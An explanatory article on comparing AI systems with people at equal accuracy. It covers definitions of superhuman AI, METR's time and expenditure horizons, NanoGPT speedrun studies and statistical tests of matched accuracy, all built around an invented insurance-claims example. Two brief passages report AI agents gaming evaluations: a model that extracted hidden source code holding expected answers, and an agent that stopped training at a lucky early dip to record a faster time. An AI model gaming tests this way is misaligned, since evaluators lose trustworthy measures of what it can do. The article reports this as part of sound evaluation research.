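# Comparing AI with people when accuracy is equal but speed, cost and consistency differ

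## What it means for AI to exceed people at equal accuracy

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and people usually start from accuracy, the share of tasks done correctly. An AI system can be as accurate as a person but finish in a tenth of the time, cost a fraction as much, run as thousands of copies or work all night. Researchers disagree about whether such a system "exceeds" human performance. They define the word differently, and they differ on whether measures of performance should include time and money.

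### The case of arithmetic

A clerk and an adding machine can both add a column of figures correctly. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a comparison in which a clerk on eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a column by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Machines were not always faster. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus operator from the Japanese postal ministry averaged 75 seconds on sets of additions, while the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan averaged 120 seconds.

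The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, combined the speeds and prices of 253 devices into one series, with hand calculation as the unit. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds, and multiplies two in 80, has a computing power of one. A million seconds of that work, or about 278 hours, cost around $500 in 1850, in 2006 prices. By 2006 a computer could do the same amount for less than a ten-billionth of a dollar. The cost had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion, or about 73 trillion relative to wages. Nearly all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. Before that, gains were roughly 3% a year, probably no faster than in the rest of the economy. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly, though more slowly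 since the mid-2010s.

Nordhaus warns of large errors in the series before 1945, and estimates for the first machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but this matters little next to a factor of seven trillion. It matters more that the tasks changed from adding ledgers to simulating car crashes, so nobody timed a clerk on the workload of 2006. The series also doesn't measure accuracy. That matters little for arithmetic, but AI systems make mistakes on most of the work that people now give them, so a comparison with people has to track several quantities at once.

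### The quantities, and an invented example

Suppose an insurance claims examiner decides whether to approve or reject claims. The examiner is right on 90% of them, takes 30 minutes on each and costs $50 an hour, or $25 a claim. An AI system that does the same job is also right on 90%, but takes 3 minutes and costs $1 per claim.

A person and an AI system may both have an accuracy of 90%, but their accuracy is matched only if a test has shown that the two figures differ by no more than a margin stated in advance. Where a grader marks work by degree, as with an essay, "score" is a broader term than "accuracy".

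Latency is the time from receiving one task to delivering its result, here 30 minutes for the examiner and 3 for the AI system. Throughput is the number of tasks that the whole system, with all its copies or workers, completes per unit of time. Systems with the same throughput can have different latencies. Ten examiners together decide 20 claims an hour, as many as one copy of the AI system, but each claim still takes them 30 minutes. Cost per correct result is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of correct results. It is $27.78 for the examiner and $1.11 for the AI system, excluding the cost of checking the decisions.

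Consistency is how little results vary across repetitions of the same or equivalent tasks. Two examiners with 90% accuracy can differ considerably in consistency if one always gets the same kind of claim wrong while the other would decide the same file differently on Monday and on Thursday. Endurance is how well performance holds up during continuous work.

Finally, a human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of group can determine whether an AI system exceeds the baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. This group is sensible for testing general mental abilities but poor for testing insurance work, because most such adults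 have never worked through a claim. A system that only ties with a professional examiner would probably be more accurate than they are.

### Rival definitions of "superhuman"

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates three ways in which an intellect could surpass a human's. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, defines the third kind as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book's chapter on these forms, compares them to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

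The guide also notes that speed gives an advantage that adding more people cannot. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner. Extra workers help more with insurance claims, because each claim can be processed independently. A system that matches people on accuracy can therefore surpass them in Bostrom's first two senses, at least within one narrow job, but not in the third.

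Surveys of AI researchers have included price in the definition of AI exceeding people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 researchers' answers to a question about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The paper's stated reason for considering price is that society would change profoundly if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used the same wording to survey 2,778 researchers and told them to consider feasibility, not adoption.

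The claims system is cheaper than the examiner but no more accurate, so it does the work "better and more cheaply" only if speed counts as a way of being better, and the wording does not settle that. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier used a looser test. Their questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defines high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". A tie meets this definition, regardless of what the machine costs.

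A single survey can use both kinds of test. For 39 single tasks, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, without comparing running costs. They also asked when machines would do work "better and more cheaply" than people, once about every task and once about every occupation. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The survey team could not explain the gap, but readers evidently add their own assumptions to such phrases.

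*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as that best engineer. Speed is measured by finished work, not by how quickly the model writes. If the work could be divided among that many copies, the company would gain the coding output of 900 of its best engineers (30 × 30) for every human research engineer it employs.

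The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since moved its main forecast to a milestone without such numbers, the "Automated Coder". AI reaches this milestone when the leading AI company, if it had to give up either its human programmers or its use of AI for coding, would give up the programmers. This definition combines quality, speed and price in one business decision. It is probably closer to what matters to the company, and harder for an outsider to check. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence without mentioning price, as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

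The "Levels of AGI" framework also leaves out price. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI as capable as a person across most tasks. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank systems by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, with "Competent" starting at the 50th percentile and "Expert" at the 90th. The top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the framework. The scale does not directly include speed or cost. Calculator software remains at level 0, "No AI", despite the seven trillion-fold fall in the price of arithmetic.

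The first definition of AGI included speed. Morris and colleagues quote Mark Gubrud's 1997 article, which described systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses only breadth and skill, measured against a well-educated adult.

Applied to claims alone, and supposing that the examiner is typical of the trade, four of these tests give four different answers:

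| Test | Speed or price required | Result for the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's speed superintelligence | Much faster than a human mind | Ten times as fast, which may or may not be "much" |
| High-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues | Cheaper than human workers | Passes on price, ties on accuracy |
| Superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic | 30 times the speed of the best worker, 30 copies per worker | At least three times too slow, unless the best examiner is slower than a typical one |
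| Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues | None | "Competent", three levels below "Superhuman" |

### Whether resources belong in the measure

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argue that measures of AI progress should include the resources a system uses as well as its accuracy. Researchers plot scores over time, these plots shape what the field rewards, and whatever the plots leave out gets neglected. For example, on a plot of error by year for MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, many systems from after 2014 look pointless because earlier ones had already reached a lower error. A plot of error against power consumption is more informative because it shows that a few specialised chips achieve a low error with very little energy.

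In its simplest form, their formula for the value of a system to a user is *U* = *B*(ψ) − Σ *C*ₓ(*r*ₓ). Here ψ is performance, *B* is what that performance is worth to the user, and each *C*ₓ is the cost of one resource *r*ₓ, such as data, hardware, computation, human labour or time. In the claims example, equal accuracy makes *B* the same for the examiner and the AI system, as long as their mistakes are equally expensive. *B* then cancels, leaving the AI system ahead by $24 a claim plus whatever the 27 minutes are worth. Comparing accuracy alone would show a tie and miss these differences, so the argument for counting resources is strongest when accuracy is equal.

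This approach has weaknesses, some of which appear in work by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. Users value things differently, so there is often no single *U*. Systems can then be compared using the Pareto front, the set of systems that no rival matches on every measure and beats on at least one. But AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, was not on that front when they plotted playing strength at Go against computation and human input. They still call it a breakthrough because it could play three games and its predecessors only one. The comparison also depends on whose interests are counted. A firm that replaces its call centre with a telephone menu saves wages, but its customers lose time and get frustrated. The necessary figures are also often missing. None of the papers on five versions of DeepMind's Go programs reported the hardware resource.

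The opposite policy is to measure ability first and treat price separately. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, roughly follows this policy with its "time horizon", which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, David Rein of METR said that price was not yet a pressing concern because AI runs on longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as a qualified person. The host, Daniel Filan, worried about models that can technically do a month of work but charge more for it than a person would. Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive and wants METR to measure cost and success together when they do. METR's separation of the two is therefore a practical choice that depends on AI being far cheaper than people.

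A more principled argument against including price in the definition is that prices can change while the system stays the same. Suppose the claims system cost $30 a claim last year, before its provider cut the price to $1. Its decisions and errors are identical, yet under a definition that includes price, it has gone from falling short of the examiner to exceeding them. Such verdicts can become outdated quickly. On Nordhaus's figures, the price of computation fell by more than half every year between the 1980s and the 1990s. The price of human work changes too. His two totals, seven trillion and 73 trillion, differ by a factor of ten because labour became about ten times as expensive.

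An evaluator should still report the price, with its date, because prices change. They can also record the underlying quantities, such as chip-hours, which do not change when a provider offers a discount. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the time needed to close a "cost and speed" gap separately from the gaps in task difficulty, but an AI coder must close all of them to qualify as superhuman. Their median estimates for the cost and speed gap are six to seven months of progress at the 2024 pace. The claims system is better described as "ten times as fast and 25 times as cheap at equal accuracy" than as "superhuman", because readers can then see which part a price change would alter.

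The other argument for leaving price out, that a cheap system may have no new ability, fails for work made up of many small pieces, though it is right for a single claim, as it was for a single sum on an adding machine. Nordhaus mentions weather forecasting among the early scientific uses of computers. Clerks could do every sum in a forecast, but the forecast is worthless if they finish after the storm. An insurer might likewise want to know how a draft rule would have changed its last 100,000 decisions. Examiners would need 50,000 hours and $2.5 million to decide those claims again, while a hundred copies of the AI system would need 50 hours and $100,000. No single decision would be better than an examiner's, but the insurer could test the rule, which it would never have paid examiners to do.

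Machines could chain billions of arithmetic operations because almost every one was correct. The claims system lacks that advantage. If each step is 90% accurate and errors are independent, a chain of ten dependent steps comes out entirely right only 35% of the time. Lower cost at equal accuracy creates new abilities where the pieces of work are independent, as claims are, or where somebody catches the errors along the way.

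Price also affects who can use an ability. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that malicious actors may gain access to a powerful capability if it needs very few resources. The best experts may have had the same skill for decades, but the number of people who can afford to use it has changed, and a ranking by human percentile doesn't show this change.

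## Choosing whether to hold accuracy or budget fixed

The claims example has so far given the examiner and the AI system one accuracy and one price each. In practice, an insurer can get more accuracy from either by spending more. An examiner who has an hour for a claim catches mistakes they would miss in ten minutes, and most AI systems improve if they can reason for longer or try several times. A comparison therefore needs a curve for each that shows how accuracy changes with spending. An evaluator can then hold the budget fixed and compare accuracy, or hold accuracy fixed and compare budgets, and the two comparisons may favor different sides.

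### Two score curves

Let *H*(*x*) be the examiner's accuracy, in percent, when the insurer spends *x* dollars on a claim, and let *A*(*x*) be the AI system's. Suppose that

*H*(*x*) = 100 − 250/*x*

*A*(*x*) = 92.5 − 2.5/*x*

Both curves fit the earlier figures, in which 90% accuracy costs $25 from the examiner and $1 from the AI system. Below $5, which pays for six minutes of work, the examiner is guessing and gets half of the approve-or-reject decisions right. Above $5, the examiner's errors halve each time spending doubles. The AI system improves quickly at first and then stalls just under 92.5%, because it gets some kinds of claim wrong however long it works on them.

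| Spent per claim | Examiner | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% (guessing) | 90% |
| $5 | 50% | 92% |
| $25 | 90% | 92.4% |
| $50 | 95% | 92.5% |
| $100 | 97.5% | 92.5% |

In a 2026 note, METR draws its curves in much the same way and collects the metrics an evaluator can derive from them. The formulas below come from that note. METR's curves for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, flatten earlier than its curves for humans. METR thinks this is accurate for most tasks today but could change.

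Spending can be measured in money, time or tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for AI models. Money is the natural choice for a chart that includes people, who don't use tokens. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher. Each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the total cost was about the same. The new model therefore looks about three times as efficient if spending is measured in tokens, but only slightly better if it is measured in dollars.

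### Fixing the budget

Most published AI test results use a fixed budget. The evaluator picks an amount *x̄* and compares *H*(*x̄*) with *A*(*x̄*). This suits an insurer that has a set sum to spend on each claim. The AI system is more accurate than the examiner at $5 (92% to 50%) and at $25 (92.4% to 90%), but the examiner is more accurate at $50 (95% to 92.5%). A reader who sees only one of these results, without its budget, will misjudge the others.

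*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found such a reversal when comparing people with AI agents on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. The study collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

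The 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so no expert worked on one problem for 32 hours. One person who keeps going for four days may do better or worse than four people starting afresh, so the human curve beyond eight hours is uncertain. METR warns that extending one attempt is not generally equivalent to adding more attempts. People also plan differently when they expect to have a week rather than a day, so evaluators should tell both people and agents their budget in advance.

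The agents in that comparison date from 2024. METR has since included RE-Bench in the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and later models have much longer horizons. The experts' narrow lead at eight hours has therefore probably disappeared. However, a time horizon is a different measure from a RE-Bench score, and it cannot show how today's models would compare with people at 32 hours.

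Rankings of AI models can change with the budget too. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked alone on a contest to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had reached 3,160 and Claude Opus 4.8's had reached 3,180 (lower is better). But Opus 4.8 finished with 3,018 to Sol's 3,042, and its run took half as long as Sol's. A 24-hour limit would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order for anyone willing to wait three days.

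Sometimes two measurements are enough to compare models without choosing whether to hold accuracy or budget fixed, because one model scores higher in less time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If extra time never lowers a score, GPT-6 Astra is ahead at every budget between 40 and 75 minutes. These figures don't show which model is better at ten minutes or at four hours.

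### Limits that are too low or too high

Suppose the provider of the claims system releases a successor with the curve *A*₂(*x*) = 100 − 10/*x*. It is also 90% accurate at $1 a claim, so an evaluator who stops every run at $1 will report no progress. But at $25 a claim, the successor reaches 99.6%, while the old system reaches 92.4%.

Real models seem to improve partly in this way. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer generations of models improved mainly by completing more tasks, more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient. METR cites this result as a reason to doubt that a single efficiency figure can summarise a new model. It is also a reason to distrust a tight token limit, which can end a run before the newer model completes a task that the older one could never complete.

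Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to limit the budget. The UK's AI Security Institute capped one of its tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate time horizons. The cap let the institute tell models apart, but the resulting horizons understate what those models can do for a user who pays for more tokens. This matters if the test is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous.

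Without a limit on the budget, a system can raise its accuracy by making more attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that calling a model repeatedly and taking a majority vote raises accuracy on many tests, and that retrying works even better when answers are easy to check. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs, solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A results table that gave only the 30% figure would not show that reaching it took a million retries.

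How much repetition helps depends on that check. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic check, somebody has to pick out the right answer, and the usual methods for doing so stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Insurance claims have no automatic check, so it is realistic for the claims system's curve to flatten.

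A common compromise is to raise the budget until the score stops improving and report that score, here about 92.5%. METR did this for its original time-horizon measurements. If the score never levels off, the evaluator has to publish the curve of score against spending, or at least its slope. Many AI curves are roughly straight when spending is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the number of points gained per doubling of spending is often a usable summary.

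### Fixing the score

The alternative is to choose a score *s̄* and find the smallest budget that reaches it, *A*⁻¹(*s̄*) for the AI system and *H*⁻¹(*s̄*) for the examiner. At 90% these are $1 and $25. Dividing the human figure by the AI figure gives the human-relative cost at a fixed score:

*H*⁻¹(*s̄*) / *A*⁻¹(*s̄*) = 25/1 = 25

Machine learning contests have for years compared machines with each other by fixing a level of performance and measuring the time or money needed to reach it. DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers opened in 2017, set an accuracy for an image classifier and ranked entries by the time and money needed to train one to that level. MLPerf, an industry benchmark that began in 2018, also times training to a set quality. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a set prediction error as fast as they can. They cut the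 time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

Two recent results show why it is useful to hold performance fixed. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Fable 5 on its coding index at less than half the cost per task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applied the same design to people working with AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. That speed-up of 1.8 times is easier to interpret than a difference in how many seconds each group cut from the script's running time.

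However, the cost ratio depends on the chosen accuracy. For the claims system, the ratio is 62.5 at 80% accuracy, where the examiner costs $12.50 and the AI system costs 20 cents. It falls to 25 at 90%, 6.25 at 92% and about 1.3 at 92.4%. There is no ratio at 95%, because the AI system can't reach that accuracy at any cost. "25 times as cheap at equal accuracy" is therefore true of the claims system only at 90%. The ratio is the same at every accuracy only if one curve is a copy of the other, stretched along the spending axis.

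For this reason an evaluator should choose which accuracy to hold fixed before seeing the curves, and should base the choice on the work, for example by using the accuracy that the insurer currently gets from its examiners. Otherwise a vendor can pick 80% and advertise a factor of 62.5. Comparing systems at a single accuracy also misses any higher accuracy that a new system can reach. The successor system costs $1 at 90%, the same as the old one, so a buyer who looks only at that figure will see no reason to upgrade.

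Contestants can exploit a fixed target too. In METR's experiments with agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, one of an agent's changes was to stop training as soon as the error first reached the target. Because the error fluctuates, a run can reach the target early by chance and record a faster time. The contest's maintainer said such a change was too brittle to accept.

### Time horizon

Accuracy on a mixed set of tasks is hard to relate to human ability, so METR's time horizon expresses performance as a length of human work instead. For a single task, an evaluator picks a reference score, finds how long people need to reach it, and records whether the AI system reaches it within a fixed budget. With 90% as the reference, the examiner needs 30 minutes, or $25. The AI system scores 92.4% for the same $25 and passes. With 95% as the reference, the examiner needs an hour, or $50, and the AI system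 fails on the same budget.

The published horizon combines many such passes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires experts to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each. It runs every AI agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

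*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, β sets how steeply that chance falls as *t* grows, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. With *h* at two hours and β at 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be half an hour. It would succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent itself takes. People easily mistake the horizon for a measure of speed, but it doesn't include the agent's speed, which METR says is typically several times a person's on tasks the agent completes. Independent short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so re-deciding 100,000 claims that each take a person half an hour is still a half-hour task repeated 100,000 times.

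Scoring runs as pass or fail discards information. If the score is continuous, the evaluator can calculate how much human work would produce the agent's score, *H*⁻¹(*A*(*x̄*)). On a budget of $5, the claims system is 92% accurate, and the examiner would need 37.5 minutes, costing $31.25, to match it. This method needs fewer runs than pass-or-fail scoring for the same precision, but it requires the whole human curve rather than one point on it.

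The human times are a weak part of the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Horizons are therefore better for tracking progress than for stating how many hours of human work a model can do.

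The same proportional increase in human time also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

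The method has too few tasks at the top of the range. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR labels measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. METR (2026) also found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or breaking a task's rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

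*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated the measurements with longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a timed task. The long tasks also favour work that a program can check. Faisal cites calculations by the author Ramez Naam from companies' internal data, which put the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

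### Expenditure horizon and cost saving

The time horizon leaves the AI system's own bill out. METR's expenditure horizon includes it, as the largest budget at which the AI system does at least as well as people who have the same money:

sup {*x* ≥ 0 : *A*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*x*)}

For the claims system, the two curves cross at *x* = $33, because setting 100 − 250/*x* equal to 92.5 − 2.5/*x* gives 247.5/*x* = 7.5. The AI system is more accurate if an insurer has less than $33 to spend on a claim, and the examiner is more accurate above that amount.

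METR uses a model of apple picking to explain why an agent that beats a person for $1,000 might not do so twice for $2,000. The agent quickly picks the fruit within its reach, but sending it back doesn't help it reach any higher. People pick more slowly but can reach higher fruit. In this model, an agent's lead depends on how much work other agents have already done on the problem, since they will have picked the same fruit.

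A related metric, the cost saving, is the most that the AI system can save its buyer before further spending would be better used on people:

max over *x* of *H*⁻¹(*A*(*x*)) − *x*

At $1 of spending, the claims system saves $24, because the examiner would charge $25 for the same accuracy. At $3 it reaches 91.7% accuracy, which would cost $30 from the examiner, and the saving peaks at $27. At $5 the saving falls to $26.25. METR considers the saving closer to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, but harder to estimate.

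The interpretation assumes that people can continue where the machine stopped, as if they had done the first $30 of work themselves. This is plausible for code, because an agent's improvement stays in the file. But an examiner who takes over a half-decided claim would probably have to read it from the beginning.

### The NanoGPT study

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun in July 2026. To estimate the human curve, its researchers interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speedup, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. The researchers also had a language model estimate the hours behind each recent record from its code and discussion. They scaled up these estimates, which fell about 37% short of the contributors' own totals, and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded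 to $2,500.

Six AI models then worked alone on the code, one run each, for up to $10,000 and five days. When METR retimed the final code from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it was no faster than the starting code, so their expenditure horizon was $0. Both had appeared to make progress during their runs, but training times vary by chance, and an agent that keeps its best time will tend to select lucky runs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

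Even the best result is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the speedrun. The maintainer judged that changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, and half of GPT-5.5's, were good enough to merge. However, the set-up made the agents expensive. They had 32 H100 chips available throughout, and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR left computing costs out of the human curve because contributors had spent only $3,000–4,000 each across all their records. It argues that a cheaper set-up would shift the agents' curves but not much change where they cross the human curve, since most of the agents' curves had flattened by that point.

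The human curve is a bigger worry. One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR did not count, although its estimate for the entire project is only 1,650 hours. METR therefore repeated the calculation with other prices for human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
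| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human price changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 overtakes it. METR had expected the speedup at the crossing to be steadier than the dollar figure. For Opus 4.8, the speedup is steadier between the upper two prices, going from about 1.3% to 1.4%, but it drops to 0.12% at $1,000. An evaluator with a human curve this uncertain should publish the whole table. The study supports the conclusion that these agents, working alone, added little to the speedrun much more strongly than it supports the exact figure of $3,300.

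Newer models would probably do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the results underwhelming but noted that the latest generation could change that. In the Prime Intellect runs, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap that the leaderboard tracks, about twice as much as the 39.4% closed by Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's study. Those runs used a different version of the contest that had no human cost curve, so nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from them.

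### When the AI system dominates

The expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually catch up with the AI as the budget grows. The successor to the claims system, with *A*₂(*x*) = 100 − 10/*x*, is at least as accurate as the examiner at every budget and more accurate at almost all of them, so it dominates and the curves don't cross at any finite budget.

| Metric | Formula | Claims system | Successor |
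|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a budget of $25 | *A*(25) | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Expenditure at a score of 90% | *A*⁻¹(90) | $1 | $1 |
| Human-relative cost at 90% | *H*⁻¹(90) / *A*⁻¹(90) | 25 | 25 |
| Human-equivalent work at a budget of $5 | *H*⁻¹(*A*(5)) | 37.5 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Expenditure horizon | sup {*x* : *A*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*x*)} | $33 | No finite value |
| Cost saving | max of *H*⁻¹(*A*(*x*)) − *x* | $27 | No upper limit |

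The cost saving fails along with the expenditure horizon, because each extra dollar spent on the successor replaces $25 of examiner time, so the total saving grows without limit. The cost ratio still works. It is 25 at 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy, because the successor reaches each level on 1/25 of the examiner's budget. METR recommends no metric over the others in general, but it singles out the cost ratio as still useful under dominance. The ratio is also the natural choice for a comparison that starts from equal accuracy, because it holds accuracy fixed.

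Holding accuracy fixed requires a score that both sides can reach. If the AI system gets 99.6% of claims right and no team of examiners ever has, there is no human cost at that score to divide by. The evaluator can then report the cost ratio at the best score examiners reach, and list the AI system's cost for higher scores separately.

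## Showing that accuracy is matched

To call the claims system "25 times as cheap at equal accuracy", an insurer needs evidence that the accuracy is equal. It can't observe true accuracy, only how many claims in a sample the system and the people each got right. Those counts will usually differ somewhat even if the two are equally accurate, and will sometimes match by luck when they aren't.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

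Researchers often infer a tie from a significance test. The test assumes that the AI and the people are equally accurate and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one under that assumption. By convention, a gap is significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A larger p-value means only that the researchers failed to show a difference. There may be no difference, or the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

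Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run contests between professional forecasters and AI bots since 2024. In the last quarter of that year, the professionals led by 8.9 points per question. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, ran from an 18.8-point lead for the professionals to a 1-point deficit, so the lead was not significant. But the bots had not caught up, and the professionals led significantly in the next two quarters, by 17.7 and 20 points.

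Suppose an insurance examiner and an AI system each decide 100 claims, and the examiner gets 90 right while the AI system gets 82. The p-value is about 0.10, so the difference isn't significant. But if 90% and 82% are the true accuracies, a test of this size will miss the difference more than 60% of the time, even though the AI system makes nearly twice as many mistakes. A vendor who wants to report equal accuracy can make a nonsignificant result more likely by testing fewer claims.

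Even if both sides get exactly 90 out of 100 right, the 95% interval on the difference is about 8 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.9 × 0.1/100) ≈ 0.083

### Testing against a margin

The evaluator should have to show that accuracy is matched. Before the test, they state a margin δ, the largest difference in accuracy they are willing to ignore. In a non-inferiority test, the AI system passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy (AI minus examiner) lies above −δ. In an equivalence test, the whole interval must lie between −δ and +δ.

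An insurer that would be happy with a more accurate system only needs evidence of non-inferiority. Strictly, matched accuracy requires evidence of equivalence, because otherwise some of the AI system's advantage may come from greater accuracy rather than from greater speed or lower cost.

If both sides have a true accuracy of *p*, a non-inferiority test needs about this many claims per side:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

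Take *p* = 0.9 and δ = 0.03. With *z*₁ = 1.645, a system that is really 3 points worse has a 5% chance of passing. With *z*₂ = 0.84, a system that is really as good as the examiner has an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. The test then needs about 1,240 claims per side. An equivalence test with the same error rate and power needs about 1,710, because the interval has to stay inside the margin at both ends.

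With 1,240 claims per side, the 90% interval that corresponds to a one-sided 5% test is about 2 points either way. The AI system therefore passes if it scores no more than about 1 point below the examiner. Many medical trials use the stricter 95% interval, as does this table:

| Claims per side | Examiner | AI system | 95% interval on the difference, in points | Significant difference? | Matched within 3 points? |
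|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 82% | −17.6 to +1.6 | No | Not shown |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | −8.3 to +8.3 | No | Not shown |
| 1,240 | 90% | 90% | −2.4 to +2.4 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 90% | 89.5% | −0.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

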